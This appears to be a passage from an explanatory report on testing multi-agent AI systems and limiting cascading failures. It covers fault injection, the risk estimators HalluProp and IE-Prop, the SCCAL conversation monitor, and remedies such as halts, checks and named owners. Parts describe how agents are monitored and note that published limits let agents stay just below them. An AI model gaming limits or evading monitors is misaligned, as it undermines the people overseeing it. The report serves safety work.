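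Testers need many runs to show that a failure is rare. If a fault doesn't spread in any of 20 runs, the true rate of spread could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs with no spread.

Finally, they repeat the test with other topologies and mixes of models, changing one at a time to see which made the difference. Four faults, five starting points, three topologies and three mixes make 180 combinations, or 54,000 runs at 300 each. Reid and colleagues warn that the computing required can become prohibitive. A practical approach is to run each combination a few times and use the remaining runs on those with the worst results.

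In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend exposing a system to real consequences in stages and comparing simulations with data from actual use. The people who supervise the agents need testing too. A company can slip known errors into the approval queue and compare how many its reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time.

### What a test cannot show about outsiders

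If the bank refuses to take part, the shops have to build a stand-in for it. Their engineers might think to give it a two-hour hold, but would have no reason to add a rule that counts payments. The purchasing agent could then pass every test and still get the real account frozen.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible stand-ins, possibly including copies of the organisation's own agent, though they consider this less valid than a joint test. Copies may also be unusually easy for the agent to work with because they tend to behave the same way it does.

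Even a joint test has limits. One example can prove that an agent is able to do something harmful, but no number of tests can prove that it isn't, especially if its owner has a reason to hide the ability. Results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens for the same few places.

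### Estimating risk before the agents start

Fault injection measures what happens after something goes wrong. In *Before Agents Speak*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before any agent in a team has written anything, which ones will give wrong answers. Their July 2026 method, HalluProp, uses only the agents' role descriptions, the user's question and a map of which agents read which others' output.

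A small trained program first estimates each agent's own risk, π, from how badly its role fits the question. It then estimates t, the chance that an error passes along each link. The total risk h for agent i is

hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) × Π (1 − tⱼᵢ × hⱼ)

where Π multiplies the brackets for every agent j that agent i reads. For example, suppose an agent has a 10% risk of its own and reads two agents that each have a 20% risk, and half of errors pass along each link. The agent stays correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so its total risk is about 27%. The program repeats the calculation a few times, because agents can influence each other in loops.

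Lin and colleagues tested HalluProp on general-knowledge, maths and medical questions, using teams built from four older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen agent that was wrong than to a randomly chosen one that was right. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. HalluProp averaged 0.85 overall and about 0.77 on medical questions. In tests with GPT-3.5, a version that ignored the spread of errors scored 0.67, while the full method scored 0.85.

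The practical gains were smaller. When the researchers cut the riskiest agent's outgoing links, the teams' average accuracy was 63.6%, almost the same as the 63.5% with GUARDIAN, the best rival method, which examines the agents' conversation. When they instead gave the riskiest agent a more cautious role, accuracy was 67.6%. Some of that gain might have come from making any agent more cautious, not just the riskiest one. Giving the same role to a randomly chosen agent would help test this, but the four rival methods did not include that comparison.

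The paper also reports that HalluProp is more than 65 times faster than having the agents debate, taking under a second instead of 65.5 seconds. But a company that wants the agents' answer still has to run the debate afterwards.

Some of the agents had deliberately vague or misleading roles, which may have made the bad ones easier to spot. In the fan example, every agent's role suited its task, so checking for mismatched roles would probably have missed the danger.

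### Estimating inherited risk from records

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates propagated risk from the record of a finished run. In HalluProp's formula, a less reliable sender can never make the receiver safer. But a receiver may correct an error or turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the October 2026 method, IE-Prop, allows for both.

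It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turn a probability p into a number that the method can add to or subtract from. For each message, a trained program reads what the sender wrote and how the receiver responded. It then produces two adjustments to the receiver's log-odds of being wrong, one for a correct sender (δ⁰) and one for a mistaken sender (δ¹). Since nobody yet knows whether the sender was right, the method averages the two using the sender's estimated risk, r:

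Adjustment = (1 − r) × δ⁰ + r × δ¹

Suppose the receiver's own answer suggests a 20% risk of error, which is a log-odds of about −1.4. The message lowers the log-odds by 0.4 if the sender was right and raises it by 2 if the sender was wrong. A sender risk of 25% raises the receiver's risk to 23%, and a sender risk of 75% raises it to 50%. The method then uses this new risk to assess the next agent in the chain.

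Ganguly and colleagues tested teams of four agents, built from very small Qwen3 models, on maths, medical and web questions. Reading the messages between agents as well as the receiver's own text raised the AUROC for the final agent by about 0.05 on average, with gains of about 0.02 in chains and 0.07 in fully linked teams. Carrying risk forward through a chain, instead of judging each sender separately, raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655, which is still much closer to guessing (0.5) than to a perfect score (1).

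IE-Prop did not always score higher than other methods. In chains of the largest model tested (4 billion parameters), an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, scored higher in four of six comparisons on maths and medical questions. IE-Prop also can't score a message until the receiver has replied, so it is better suited to choosing which finished results a person should check than to stopping errors as they spread.

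### Watching the pattern of conversation

A third method, SCCAL, monitors agents while they work. Luo, Fan and colleagues introduced it in March 2026 in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*. It is based on the idea that a group's pattern of influence may become distorted while every message still looks harmless.

The method draws a map of the agents in each round, with stronger links where one agent's message closely resembles what another has just said. It then calculates the curvature κ of each link:

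κ = 1 − W/d

Here d is the distance between two agents on the map, and W is the average distance needed to move from one agent's contacts to the other's. If two neighbouring agents have the same contacts, W is 0 and the curvature is 1, which may indicate an echo chamber. If their contacts are three steps apart, the curvature is −2, which indicates a bottleneck. SCCAL learns from normal conversations how the messages and curvatures usually change together, and raises an alarm when they differ from its prediction.

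Luo and colleagues simulated about 2,000 normal conversations and 2,000 risky ones, each with 12 to 15 agents.

| Method | AUROC with an attacker | AUROC without an attacker | Rounds of warning with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message text only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 |
| Conventional network analysis | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 |
| SCCAL | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 |

SCCAL's gain over reading the text alone is large, at 0.17 with an attacker and 0.21 without one. Its gain over the best simpler method in each case is smaller, at 0.11 and 0.06. The paper also reports 3.4 rounds of warning without an attacker. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers measure warning time back from the first openly harmful message, and they say these failures produced no such message.

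False alarms could be a serious problem in practice. In harmless but unusually close-knit conversations, SCCAL raised a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 32% for curvature alone. If one close-knit conversation in a thousand went wrong, a 7% rate would produce about 70 false alarms for each real failure, even if the method caught every failure. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the delays and human involvement of real systems.

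All three methods need information from inside the system, such as role descriptions or messages. In the fan example, no single organisation had this information for all three applications.

### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies address different mechanisms, and each can fail in its own way.

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks between steps | Errors passed from one application to the next | Computing and staff time | The checker sees only the wrong record, or shares the first agent's blind spot |
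| Fewer or slower links | Cascades and feedback loops | Lost speed, and fewer chances for agents to correct each other | One organisation slows down while another's deadline keeps running |
| Limits that halt activity | Feedback loops and bursts of mistaken actions | Interrupted legitimate work | The limit is badly set, or stops only one side |
| Varied models | Faults in one model | More combinations to test | The models make the same mistakes |
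| A fallback supplier | Outages and bad updates | A second contract and regular rehearsals | Both suppliers depend on the same service |
| A named responsible party | Duties that no one takes on | Staff time and slower decisions | The person lacks information or authority |

### Checks between steps

An easy check is to make agents fill in a form instead of writing free text. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport and ticket class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the blank fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

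Forms catch missing information better than false information. A mistaken "25 mg" still fits the dose box, so the hospital would need another rule to flag unusually high doses. Two companies can also interpret the same box differently. A supplier might use "deadline" to mean when a payment must arrive, while a shop uses it to mean when it must send the payment.

An agent's authority can change during a task, so it needs to be checked more than once. In another example from the report, a company lets an agent spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before committing would have prevented this.

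People can check things that software can't, but only a limited number of them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each held payment can clear 96 in an eight-hour day, so a thousand payments a day would need 11 reviewers. With fewer, reviewers tend to start approving payments without checking them carefully. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it. Software could approve small, reversible actions without human review.

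### Slowing things down and stopping them

Delays give people time to step in. Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory wait between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, and a cooling-off period for purchases. But the delay from the bank's hold backfired because the time limit on the supplier's reservation kept running. A delay works better if it pauses the other parties' deadlines too, for example through a rule that goods stay reserved while a bank reviews the payment.

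Another approach keeps the language model out of the fast part of a system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs for power grids, vehicles and other machines in which the model only sets goals, every few seconds or minutes. A conventional controller acts on those goals within milliseconds and enforces the safety limits. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last setting.

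This design can limit the damage from a wrong answer. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setting, a setting that is wrong by ε changes the output by at most L × ε. For example, if each degree on a heating target changes the power by at most half a kilowatt, a target that is four degrees too high adds at most two kilowatts. This is only useful if ε is also limited, and a model can occasionally be wrong by a very large amount. The controller may also be using a setting that is out of date. Du and Chan note that most of these designs still lack a formal proof of stability.

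Halts are a less targeted measure. Reid and colleagues compare them with stock-market circuit breakers, and suggest limits on how often an agent acts, how much it spends and how many tools it uses. A system can respond in stages, first slowing the agents and then pausing them. In the bank freeze, the shops could still have paid their staff if the fraud checker had started by blocking only further payments to the supplier.

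Publishing the limits lets agents stay just below them, so Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret when the limits protect a shared resource. But an agent doing legitimate work can easily hit an undisclosed limit, as the purchasing agent did. A halt must reach every agent involved. In 2010, pausing the whole futures market helped prices recover, while trading firms that withdrew separately left fewer buyers. Within a company, stopping a coordinator may leave its helper agents running unless the stop signal reaches them or they have an expiry time.

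### Varied models and fallback suppliers

A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time and a person steps in whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. If the second model is wrong in half the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times as many. Adding more models that share these errors would barely help. A company should measure how often candidate models fail together on its own tasks before paying for several.

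Diversity also doesn't stop an error from spreading through shared files. The agents that spent days searching for a contact list that never existed came from more than one company. Reid and colleagues therefore describe diversity as a limited barrier. A label showing who created the file and from what source would have been more useful.

A fallback supplier mainly protects against outages. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's outages come from a cloud service they share, both will be down at the same time for at least 8.8 hours a year. The software that switches between them can also become a shared weakness, as LiteLLM did.

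The fallback model needs its own tests because it may behave differently from the main model, even with the same instructions and tools. Some applications are better off with a fallback that doesn't use a language model. A shop, for example, could repeat last week's order.

### Naming someone responsible

A named person can make sure that someone tests the whole system and is able to stop it. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a named owner and deciding who is accountable before anything goes wrong. Deciding in advance matters most for accidents like the frozen account, where a complete record would show several reasonable actions and no decisive mistake. In experiments, naming one agent as safety lead also helped on one of two tasks.

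The owner needs the authority to pause agents, withdraw their access and reverse their actions. In the fan example, no one would have had that authority over all three applications. Owners can also be hard to identify when agents share login details. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

### Who could require these measures

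A company that runs all its own agents can impose any of these measures itself. When several organisations are involved, someone has to set common rules. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because an international body sets shared standards.

A marketplace or payment network could do this through its terms of membership, which could require members to join tests, keep signed records of their agents' actions, report failures to each other and follow an agreed process for disputes. There are early examples of the necessary cooperation. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, which carries messages between banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent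 made a purchase. In the fan example, a similar signal would have let the bank apply a different burst rule to software.

Membership rules are especially important where an organisation benefits from the harm. A shop has reason to prevent frozen accounts, but a seller whose agent keeps prices high has little reason to stop the agent. Voluntary restraint is also hard to sustain, as in the shared computer cluster example.

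Regulators can impose rules on organisations that would not volunteer, but usually only within one industry or country. A financial regulator could require the bank to test its fraud checker with software customers, but would normally have no power over a fan supplier's sales agent. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to the providers of the most capable models, not to the owners of connected applications. Financial regulators are also still gathering evidence, and Project Logos, their simulation of LLM portfolio managers, began only in June 2026.

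Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify gaps that no single company can fill. On the open internet, for example, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so an agent barred for bad behaviour can return under another name. The researchers suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise an identity system, but none has taken on the job.

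Some of the tools that such rules would rely on don't exist yet either. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, announced up to $10 million for researchers (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The money is for realistic test environments, research on how groups of agents behave, secure identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents already in use. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* says that market forces will solve some of the problems between different owners' agents but not others.

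Incident reporting has a similar gap, because public databases miss most failures that never reach the news. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations whose agents share an environment agree to report failures to one another, including those they contained. An error that begins in one company may cause damage in another, and without such reports each company would have to discover the same problem on its own.
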